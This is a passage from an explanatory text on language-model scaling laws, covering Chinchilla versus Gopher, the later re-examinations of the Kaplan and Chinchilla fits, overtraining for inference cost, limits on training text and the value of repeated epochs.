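L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

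The data term shrank by 0.088, while the smaller model raised the size term by only 0.031. Total loss fell by just under 3%, and excess loss by about a fifth.

Almost five-sixths of Gopher's excess loss came from limited data. At the best split, α times the size term equals β times the data term, but for Gopher the first is 0.018 and the second is 0.070, about four times as large. Making the model larger could have reduced the loss only slightly. Even a model with unlimited parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, would have a predicted loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. Megatron-Turing NLG, which is larger than Gopher, has a predicted loss of 1.99, the same as Gopher's to two decimal places.

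The short formula 6 × N × D gives a training budget of 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The fuller count by Hoffmann and colleagues puts Gopher within about 2% of Chinchilla's figure. Even if the short formula were right, the difference would explain little of Chinchilla's gain over Gopher, because cutting Chinchilla's training to 1.2 trillion tokens would lower its budget to 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP and raise its predicted loss by less than 0.01.

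With the published constants, the formula's optimum for Chinchilla's compute budget is a model with 32 billion parameters, about half Chinchilla's size, trained on 3 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.93, less than 0.01 below Chinchilla's. The move from Gopher to Chinchilla lowered the predicted loss by 0.06.

### Testing the prediction

The team first tested the 2020 rule against their own estimate at a small budget of 10²¹ FLOP. The best model size for this budget was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 rule and 2.86 billion according to the training curves. They trained models of 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, peak learning rate and depth-to-width ratio. The smaller model, which trained on about 60 billion tokens instead of 35 billion, finished with a lower loss.

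For the large test, the researchers chose 70 billion parameters from a range of 40 to 70 billion because that size required less text and suited their hardware. Chinchilla kept Gopher's 80 layers but was half as wide. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests given to both models.

| Test | Task | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
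| BIG-bench | 62 varied language and reasoning tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h | Questions about passages from school exams | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions, with no sources to consult | 63.6 | 73.2 |
| LAMBADA | Guessing the last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 81.8 | 81.8 |

On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Chinchilla scored 90.9% in international law, compared with Gopher's 77.7%, but only 32% in college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37%. A forecaster could not have worked out these differences from the formula, which predicted only a single drop in loss of about 0.06.

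Direct forecasts of these scores had also been too low. In 2021, the average prediction of 73 forecasters was that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the second figure 15 months early. It used no more compute than Gopher, so a forecaster who looked only at the growth of compute would have missed the improvement.

Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of varied texts. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight than the question-answering tests, because a model trained on several times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages. When the team had each model write 25,000 passages without a prompt, an automatic classifier rated the two sets about equally toxic, despite Chinchilla's lower loss.

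The smaller model also needs much less compute and memory to run. At about 2 × N operations per token, Chinchilla uses 140 billion operations to read or write a token, while Gopher uses 560 billion. Chinchilla's parameters take up a quarter as much memory. These savings apply each time someone uses the model and during any further training.

### How much of the gain came from the split

Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than model size and amount of data, so comparing them was not a perfectly clean test. The team also used a newer optimiser (the rule that converts each batch's errors into adjustments to the parameters), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, altered the tokenizer slightly and changed the proportions of the different kinds of text. In a separate test on 680-million-parameter models, Chinchilla's optimiser and more precise copy clearly gave a lower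 loss than Gopher's setup.

Part of Chinchilla's advantage therefore came from better training methods. The small comparison at 10²¹ FLOP is cleaner evidence for the new split, although its two models differed in size by a factor of only 1.7, compared with a factor of four between Gopher and Chinchilla.

Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 768 billion tokens, only 1.4 per parameter, but it used several times Chinchilla's compute and outperformed it on a range of tasks. This is consistent with the Chinchilla result, since a large enough budget can make up for a poor split. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) noted in a post on DeepMind's website, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, that their methods predicted PaLM's advantage, assuming that it had trained on the same text as Chinchilla. The published formula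 gives a loss of 1.92 for PaLM and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

For PaLM's budget they recommended 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. The formula gives that model a loss of 1.89. By this estimate, moving from Chinchilla to PaLM achieved only about a quarter of the improvement possible with the extra compute.

### What the study left untested

Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and they trained each model once. Their largest isoFLOP budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Gopher's budget was about 190 times larger, and they tested nothing in between. Chinchilla's success is strong evidence that 280 billion parameters was too many for that budget. It is much weaker evidence on whether the best size was 40 billion or 70 billion, because the formula predicts nearly the same loss across that range.

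The best model size may also not follow a single power law. When the team fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range, the best size grew more slowly with compute at higher budgets. They left this slowdown out of their projections and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large budgets. If so, a developer with far more compute than Gopher's would need more than 20 tokens per parameter.

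The runs behind the scaling laws all used less than one pass through the text, so they don't show what happens when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. Chinchilla's own training, however, included 1.24 passes through MassiveText's main set of web pages and 3.4 passes through Wikipedia. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 220 times Gopher's compute and 21 trillion tokens, roughly nine times as much text as DeepMind had collected.

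## Checking a fit: why the two studies disagreed and how well Chinchilla's numbers hold

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50, a difference too large to be chance. Researchers have since traced the gap to a few choices in Kaplan's study that distorted the results for its smaller models. They have also found mistakes in one of Chinchilla's three fits. With those mistakes corrected, about 20 training tokens per parameter is a well-supported estimate for ordinary text models near the scale of the experiments, but the uncertainty grows quickly at larger scales.

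### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had estimated the loss from short training by measuring it partway through much longer runs, when the learning rate was still too high for a short run. This made short training look less effective than it could be, which Hoffmann and colleagues thought had contributed to the advice to put most extra compute into larger models.

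"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" showed that a learning-rate schedule much longer than the training run raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size. If it raises the loss of every candidate model by about the same amount, the same model is still best.

### Parameters left out of the count

Pearce and Song looked instead at how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The 2020 counts left out the embedding table. When a network keeps its proportions as it grows, the table grows with the network's width and the rest grows with the cube of the width. Writing N for the count without embeddings, they fitted this relation to the Chinchilla models:

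total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

The embedding table adds about 5% to the parameter count when the rest of the network has a billion parameters. When the rest has a million, the table has almost five times as many. The two are equal at about 10 million parameters each.

Pearce and Song put this relation into Chinchilla's loss formula. In a tiny model, most parameters are in the embedding table, so making the rest of the network eight times larger only doubles the total. The size term then falls as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α), and the exponent for the best model size changes from β / (α + β) to β / (α/3 + β), or from 0.51 to 0.76 with corrected Chinchilla constants. The best model size, measured without embeddings, therefore follows a curve whose slope changes with scale, and the models in the 2020 study lie on both sides of the bend.

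They fitted a straight line to that curve using 20 simulated models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, roughly the range of the 2020 study. The exponent was 0.74 with Chinchilla's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. Chinchilla's law therefore gives an exponent close to 0.73 when measured the way Kaplan's team measured it.

They then trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Switching from one learning-rate schedule per model to six, each matched to a different training length, raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, it should have fallen. The experiment shows that the counting method can produce the gap, but because these models were tiny and read passages of only 16 tokens, it doesn't show how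 much of the gap the method caused in 2020.

The same calculation also narrows a second disagreement, over the exponent relating loss to compute. The 2020 study reported 0.057, while Chinchilla's constants imply 0.155 to 0.178. But Chinchilla's exponents describe only the loss above a floor, whereas the 2020 exponent describes total loss and assumes no floor. When Pearce and Song fitted the 2020 formula to their simulated small models, they got 0.066 to 0.069.

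### Repeating the 2020 experiment

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the experiment with compute budgets close to the original ones. They trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, in more than 900 runs. They started with the 2020 settings and corrected them one at a time.

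| Settings | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb, across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimiser tuned, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

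The starting exponents are above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to correct for batches that were too large for small models.

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This takes computation, whereas the embedding table only requires looking up a row. Kaplan's models used the same parameters for both, which may be why the 2020 compute estimates left out the last layer as well as the table. This omission leaves out over 90% of the parameters that do the computing in Porian and colleagues' smallest model, but only 8% in their largest. Pearce and Song identified essentially the same counting problem.

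Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. In the 2020 study, it lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Small models had to train for longer than would otherwise have been best to get past it. The best number of tokens therefore started high and grew slowly, so it appeared that most extra compute should go to making models larger. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model a warm-up of one token per parameter.

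The fixed batch size of 524,288 tokens caused a similar problem, because the best small models finished training after only a few hundred updates. The tuned batch sizes ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest.

Counting the last layer closed 48% of the gap between the first and last exponents on OpenWebText2 and 38% on RefinedWeb. Shortening the warm-up closed about 30% on each, and tuning closed the remaining 25% to 31%. These shares might differ if the corrections came in another order. They also describe the raw exponent, whereas the published 0.73 already included an adjustment for batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the long warm-up and left the last layer out of the count, they got 0.72, so those two errors are enough to explain the published gap.

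Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. At these budgets, the best runs used fewer than 10 billion tokens. Under the 2020 schedule, the learning rate would have fallen by less than 1.5% by then, so it was nearly constant for all the candidates. Hoffmann and colleagues were wrong to attribute the disagreement to the decay, but the warm-up, which is also part of the schedule, did matter. Matching the decay to each run is still worthwhile for predicting loss, because it lowers the loss substantially even at the larger budgets.

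Both re-examinations therefore find that how parameters are counted matters a great deal and that learning-rate decay matters very little. Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem. Porian and colleagues have better evidence on the size of each effect because their compute budgets were about a thousand times larger than Pearce and Song's.

All three errors shrink as models grow. The last layer becomes a smaller part of the network, a fixed warm-up becomes a smaller part of training, and large models are less sensitive to tuning. Because the errors were largest for small models, they changed the slope of the fitted line, and extrapolating that line extended the error to models the size of GPT-3.

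This was hard to see in the loss curve. Long warm-ups and large batches made the loss of small models too high, while the incomplete count understated their compute, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Porian and colleagues' loss curve from the 2020 settings almost matches the one from their fully tuned runs. This may help explain how the 2020 law could predict GPT-3's loss well and still give the wrong model size.

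When extended more than 20,000-fold in compute to Chinchilla's budget, their final fit gives a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size. This result, from a different team using different text and much smaller models, strongly supports an exponent near 0.50.

### Refitting Chinchilla's loss formula

In the Chinchilla paper, the loss formula gave a much smaller model at Gopher's compute budget than the other two methods did. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted to refit the formula but did not have the original measurements, so they recovered them from a figure in the paper. Each point's position gave a run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered data for 245 runs and excluded five that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

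The published formula did not match these points, mostly because of rounding. Writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The rest of the mismatch arose because the program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the value being minimized so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best constants. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this.

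The same fault explains why some of the confidence intervals were so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent from the loss formula. To estimate such an interval, researchers refit the formula to many random samples of the runs and see how much the answer varies. Because the search barely moved from its starting point each time, the answers hardly varied. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval is about 50 times wider. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would need about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

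| Constant | Original fit | Revised fit | Standard error of revised fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for parameters, β / (α + β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

For Gopher's compute budget, the revised constants give a best model of 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla and agrees with the other two methods. The revised floor E is also higher, so in a long-range projection there is less loss for scaling to remove.

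The individual constants are much less certain than the ratio. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five unusual runs back, B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, and β rose to 0.45, but the best ratio was still only about 26 tokens per parameter. A larger B can make up for a larger β over the range of the data, so the runs don't determine either one precisely. Czech and colleagues found that A and B are hard to determine even from noiseless artificial data. They therefore search only over α and β and use ordinary linear regression to find the best E, A and B for each pair, which makes the search much less likely to stop at the wrong values.

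Uncertainty about the ratio also grows with scale. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the revised fit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the best model would therefore have between about 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

### How wrong the parameter counts could be

An incomplete parameter count had skewed the 2020 study's results, so Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much a wrong count would change Chinchilla's result. They altered the model sizes in four ways and refitted the loss formula each time.

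| Change to the model sizes | Effect on the fit | Effect on the best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all of them by one factor | A changes, α hardly does | Moves to a new level but stays flat as compute grows |
| Add or subtract a fixed number | α ranges from 0.20 to 0.48 | Rises with compute after adding, falls after subtracting |
| Stretch or compress the range of sizes | Stretching lowers α, compressing raises it | Falls with compute after stretching, rises after compressing |
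| Add random noise | All constants become less certain | Becomes higher and much less certain |

Miscounting every model's parameters by the same factor does little harm, because changing the coefficient A compensates for it. If every count is twice the true one, multiplying A by 2^α leaves the predicted losses unchanged. Adding or subtracting a fixed number is more serious, since 40 million parameters is nearly all of the smallest Chinchilla model but a negligible share of the largest.

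Leaving out embeddings resembles subtraction, because it removes a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. In the most extreme subtraction tested, α fell to 0.20. With β near its revised value of 0.37, the exponent for parameters would be about 0.65, more than halfway from Chinchilla's result to the 2020 one.

These tests make it unlikely that a modest counting error produced the figure of 20. But they reuse Chinchilla's runs, so they provide no evidence on whether other text or other kinds of model would give the same ratio.

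### Several curves through the same points

Forecasters usually work with a single fitted curve, though quite different curves can match the same runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how much the curves can differ on four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They applied the standard fitting procedure, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended the highest and lowest of these curves to 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the data set, the two curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

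These are the extremes among acceptable fits, so they do not show the typical error. Loss also changes so slowly with compute that a modest disagreement about loss becomes a large one about compute. Some of the spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But better optimisation does not always solve the problem. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that calculates the full range of predictions from all near-best fits. A forecaster could report that range instead of a single curve.

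*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats the fit as a straight line on logarithmic axes and shows that errors in the runs at either end of the range distort an extrapolation most. Suppose a team measures the loss at five budgets, each ten times the last, and extends the line to a budget 100 times the largest. If the loss at the middle budget is 1% too high, the forecast is about 0.2% too high. The same error at the largest budget makes the forecast 1% too high. At the smallest budget, it makes the line fall more steeply, so the forecast is 0.6% too low.

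IsoFLOP experiments have a related weakness, because researchers have to guess the best model size before choosing which sizes to train. Czech and colleagues found that the exponents still come out right if the guess is off by the same factor at every compute budget, but not if the error grows with the budget. They saw signs of a growing error in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models.

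The formula itself may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with one in which the effects of model size and data interact, as they did in Kaplan's. The two formulas had similar errors on the most distant runs held out for testing when they were fitted to the whole of Farseer, a large collection of training runs. When fitted to a smaller, L-shaped selection of those runs, Chinchilla's formula had about six times the error of the new one.

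### Whether the ratio is the same everywhere

The evidence is better for a common exponent than for a common ratio. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents for parameters and data, α and β, are both 1/3. If so, the best model size grows as C^0.5, which matches both the Chinchilla runs and Farseer, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B / A)³ at every budget. A and B can differ between kinds of text and model, and a 10% rise in B alone raises the best ratio by a third.

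The effect of data quality is unsettled. DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text, reasoning that better text favours larger models and fewer tokens. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection. They suspect DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the collection is small for the compute used. The developers of MiniCPM, another language model, found the best ratio was well above 20 tokens per parameter and credited improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still got ratios close to Chinchilla's.

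Architecture seems to have some effect on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) measures this ratio separately for several designs. Looped models, which pass the text through the same layers more than once, did best with slightly more tokens per stored parameter than a standard transformer.

The tokenizer may also matter, since the same passage can be 1,000 tokens under one tokenizer and 1,200 under another. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) therefore measures training data in bytes and treats the number of bytes per token as a separate variable.

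Outside ordinary text, even the exponent can change. For models trained on molecules written as strings of characters, *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reports that the best ratio fell steadily as compute rose from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP. Czech and colleagues cite a model of mixed audio and text for which β is 1.56 times α. The exponent for parameters is then 0.61, so a larger share of extra compute should go into model size than for text alone.

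### A checklist for a published fit

1. Compare the range of the runs with the distance of the forecast. A fit that covers a factor of 1,000 in compute is a weak basis for a forecast another factor of 1,000 away. It also helps to refit without the smallest models. If the exponent moves, the relation is probably bending.

2. Look at how each run was trained. The warm-up should be short compared with the run, the batch size should suit the model, and for predictions of loss the learning rate should finish falling when the run ends.

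3. Find out what the authors count as a parameter, and whether their compute figures include the last layer. Pearce and Song recommend using total parameters and total compute, but published studies still differ, so their exponents may not be comparable.

4. Look for a larger run that the authors predicted before using it in the fit. Porian and colleagues trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times their largest earlier budget, and its loss of 2.94 fell on the predicted trend. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also recommends repeating runs with different random seeds, which shows how much of a miss could be chance.

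5. Ask whether the confidence interval is plausible for the number of runs. Halving its width takes about four times as many runs, so a very narrow interval from a few hundred runs suggests a fault in the fitting. Even a sound interval usually assumes that the formula is correct, and the true uncertainty of a distant forecast is wider.

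## Choosing a different ratio: running costs, scarce data and sparse models

Even a well-checked fit gives only the split between parameters and tokens that minimises loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Many developers now depart from that split by training smaller models on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Text may also become too scarce for the largest models to follow that split. Sparse models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, have a different best ratio from the dense models in the Chinchilla study.

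### Paying for use as well as training

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and the finished model needs about 2 × N more for each token it reads or writes. If it serves T tokens over its lifetime, then

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the N and D that make this total as small as possible while the loss stays at a chosen level. With Chinchilla's loss formula, the best split satisfies

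α × A / N^α = (1 + T / 3D) × β × B / D^β

If nobody uses the model, T is zero and the equation reduces to the Chinchilla condition. If the model serves three times as many tokens as it trained on, the bracket equals 2. The left side must then be twice as large as β times the data term, so the best choice is a smaller model trained on more text. The equation has no simple solution for N, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

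Even moderate use shifts the best split toward a smaller model trained on more data. Near the compute-optimal point, a slightly smaller model needs almost no extra training compute to reach the same loss, and it uses less compute for every token it serves.

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Under the published loss formula, that model would train on about 1.5 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a model with 13.6 billion parameters reaches the same loss when trained on 2.84 times as much text.

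| | 30 billion parameters | 13.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.5 trillion | 4.3 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Compute to serve 10 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Total | 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

The smaller model needs about 30% more compute to train but less than half as much to run, so the total falls by about 28%. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model needs only about 0.6 trillion training tokens. Running the model then makes up more of the total, and switching to the smaller model saves about 41%.

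Counting operations understates the advantage of small models, because a chip that generates text one token at a time may reach only 1% of its peak speed, compared with about 50% in training. Sardana and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model serving 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more operations than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. However, their method requires the developer to guess demand before training starts.

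### Overtraining in practice

Meta followed a scaling law for the largest Llama 3 model and deliberately departed from it for the smaller ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes isoFLOP runs with 40 million to 16 billion parameters and budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. The optimal number of tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is the compute budget. Extrapolated to Meta's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest budget in those runs, the fit gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The exact split between parameters and tokens mattered little, because the isoFLOP curves became flatter near their minima as the budget grew.

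The ratio of 41 is twice Chinchilla's, but some of the difference may come from the fitting method. Czech and colleagues traced a 60% excess in tokens to Meta's parabolas. Without that excess, the same budget would allow about 610 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 17.

Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter model on about as much text as its largest model, which gave the smaller model nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Other developers of open models have used even higher ratios.

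| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 140 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 17 billion active, 109 billion in total | 40 trillion | 2,400 per active parameter |

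Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. As a rough estimate from the corrected Chinchilla constants, a compute-optimal model with 33 billion parameters could reach the same predicted loss with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth as much. But the 8-billion-parameter model uses about 50 billion fewer operations for every token it serves, so these savings offset the extra training compute after roughly 12 trillion tokens.

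That estimate uses the loss formula well outside the range where Hoffmann and colleagues tested it. Sardana and colleagues checked higher ratios by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others showed no plateau in tests up to 1,000. But when the team fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it predicted more benefit from additional text than the longer runs showed. The actual break-even point for Llama 3 8B therefore probably lies beyond 12 trillion tokens.

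Heavy overtraining may also make a model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to parameters becoming more sensitive to change during pretraining, so that fine-tuning disturbs more of what the model has learned. The effect could matter in practice because small commercial models have similar or higher ratios of tokens to parameters, but a billion-parameter model is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in other models. Meta reports that its overtrained Llama 3 models did better than compute-optimal models with the same running cost.

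### The text needed for 1,000 times the compute

Under the Chinchilla result, the best number of tokens grows as the square root of compute, so a thousand times as much compute calls for about 32 times as much text. The total also depends on the starting point. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 6.8 trillion tokens for a budget of about 10²⁵ FLOP, while the Llama 3 study supports a higher figure.

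| Basis for the estimate | Tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP | Tokens at 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 18 trillion | 580 trillion |
| Chinchilla's projection, growing as C^0.50 | 21.5 trillion | 680 trillion |
| Llama 3's projection, growing as C^0.53 | 28 trillion | 1,100 trillion |

People may not have written that much usable text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their estimate allows for differences in quality and for some repetition. The unfiltered web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had copied before 2023 came to about 240 trillion tokens, and developers discard most such pages.

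The stock of web text also grows slowly, by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to estimates cited by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. That growth in compute doubles the compute-optimal number of tokens each year. Starting from the 40 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Scout, three years of doubling would reach 320 trillion.

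A shortage of text would slow progress before stopping it, because a developer could still spend compute on a larger model. The corrected Chinchilla constants give a rough estimate of how much compute this would waste. For a budget of 10²⁹ FLOP, they put the best split at about 35 trillion parameters and 480 trillion tokens. The table shows what happens with less text if the model reads it once and is made large enough to use the whole budget.

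| Tokens available | Parameters | Compute for the same loss with unlimited text | Useful part of a 1,000-fold increase from 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion | 56 trillion | 9.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 930-fold |
| 100 trillion | 170 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 430-fold |
| 40 trillion | 420 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 140-fold |

The shortage would hardly matter with 300 trillion tokens, but with 40 trillion it would waste about six-sevenths of the compute. These figures extrapolate the formula to a compute budget more than 100,000 times Chinchilla's, and a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters would be extremely expensive to run. Still, they show that a forecast can hold despite a moderate shortage of text, but not if the usable supply stays near the size of today's largest training sets.

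### How quickly repeated text loses its value

The simplest way to stretch a limited supply is to train on it more than once. Each complete pass is an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models of up to 9 billion parameters and training runs of up to 900 billion tokens. For a fixed compute budget, up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as an equal amount of fresh text. They proposed replacing D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective number of tokens:

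effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant, estimated at about 15, that sets how fast repeated text loses value. With that estimate, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique text and 16 epochs about 10.5 times, and the limit for any number of epochs is 16 times.

Under this formula more repetition always helps a little. In practice it can do harm, because a model eventually begins to memorise the text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They kept Chinchilla's formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version the penalty is

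P × R × N / U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. This version also fitted Muennighoff's published runs better than Muennighoff's own formulas did.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each law predicted to be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best model under their own law had 2.2 billion parameters and trained for three epochs. It reached a perplexity of 17.7. The best model under Muennighoff's law had 950 million parameters, trained for seven epochs and reached 19.3. Under Chinchilla's law, which treats every token as new, the best model had 700 million parameters, trained for ten epochs and reached 20.4.

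Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decay directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on fresh and repeated text and asked how many fresh tokens would have given each repeated run the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. With further epochs the average value fell, reaching one half when the total number of epochs was about

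2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

Repeats of the training text lose half their value after about 5.5 epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about 10.6 epochs at 300. Overtrained models can therefore be trained on the same text more times before that happens.

In a separate set of runs that held the unique text fixed at the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. That number barely changed when the unique text grew in proportion to the model. This difference helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving to the next was much worse than spreading the repeats across the run.

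If the same rule held at the frontier, 40 trillion unique tokens used 5.5 times would be as useful as about 130 trillion fresh ones. That would ease the shortage at 10²⁹ FLOP but still fall well short of the 480 trillion needed. The rule comes from models at least a thousand times smaller than today's largest, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

### Learning more from the same text

How much repeated data harms performance also depends on the training method. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, makes memorisation harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the standard weight decay reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

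Kim and colleagues went further and asked how low the loss could go with a fixed 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. When they used much stronger weight decay and retuned the learning rate and number of epochs, the loss kept falling as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43, the predicted loss for a single model of unlimited size. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models lowered the loss further, and three models of 300 million parameters each were enough to beat 3.43.

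The team estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result of all their improvements combined. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit, so most of the extra compute can be confined to training. Their fits predict similar savings with more text. But the experiments used 200 million tokens, about a 200,000th of the largest published training sets, so the fivefold saving is encouraging but not reliable enough to use in a forecast.

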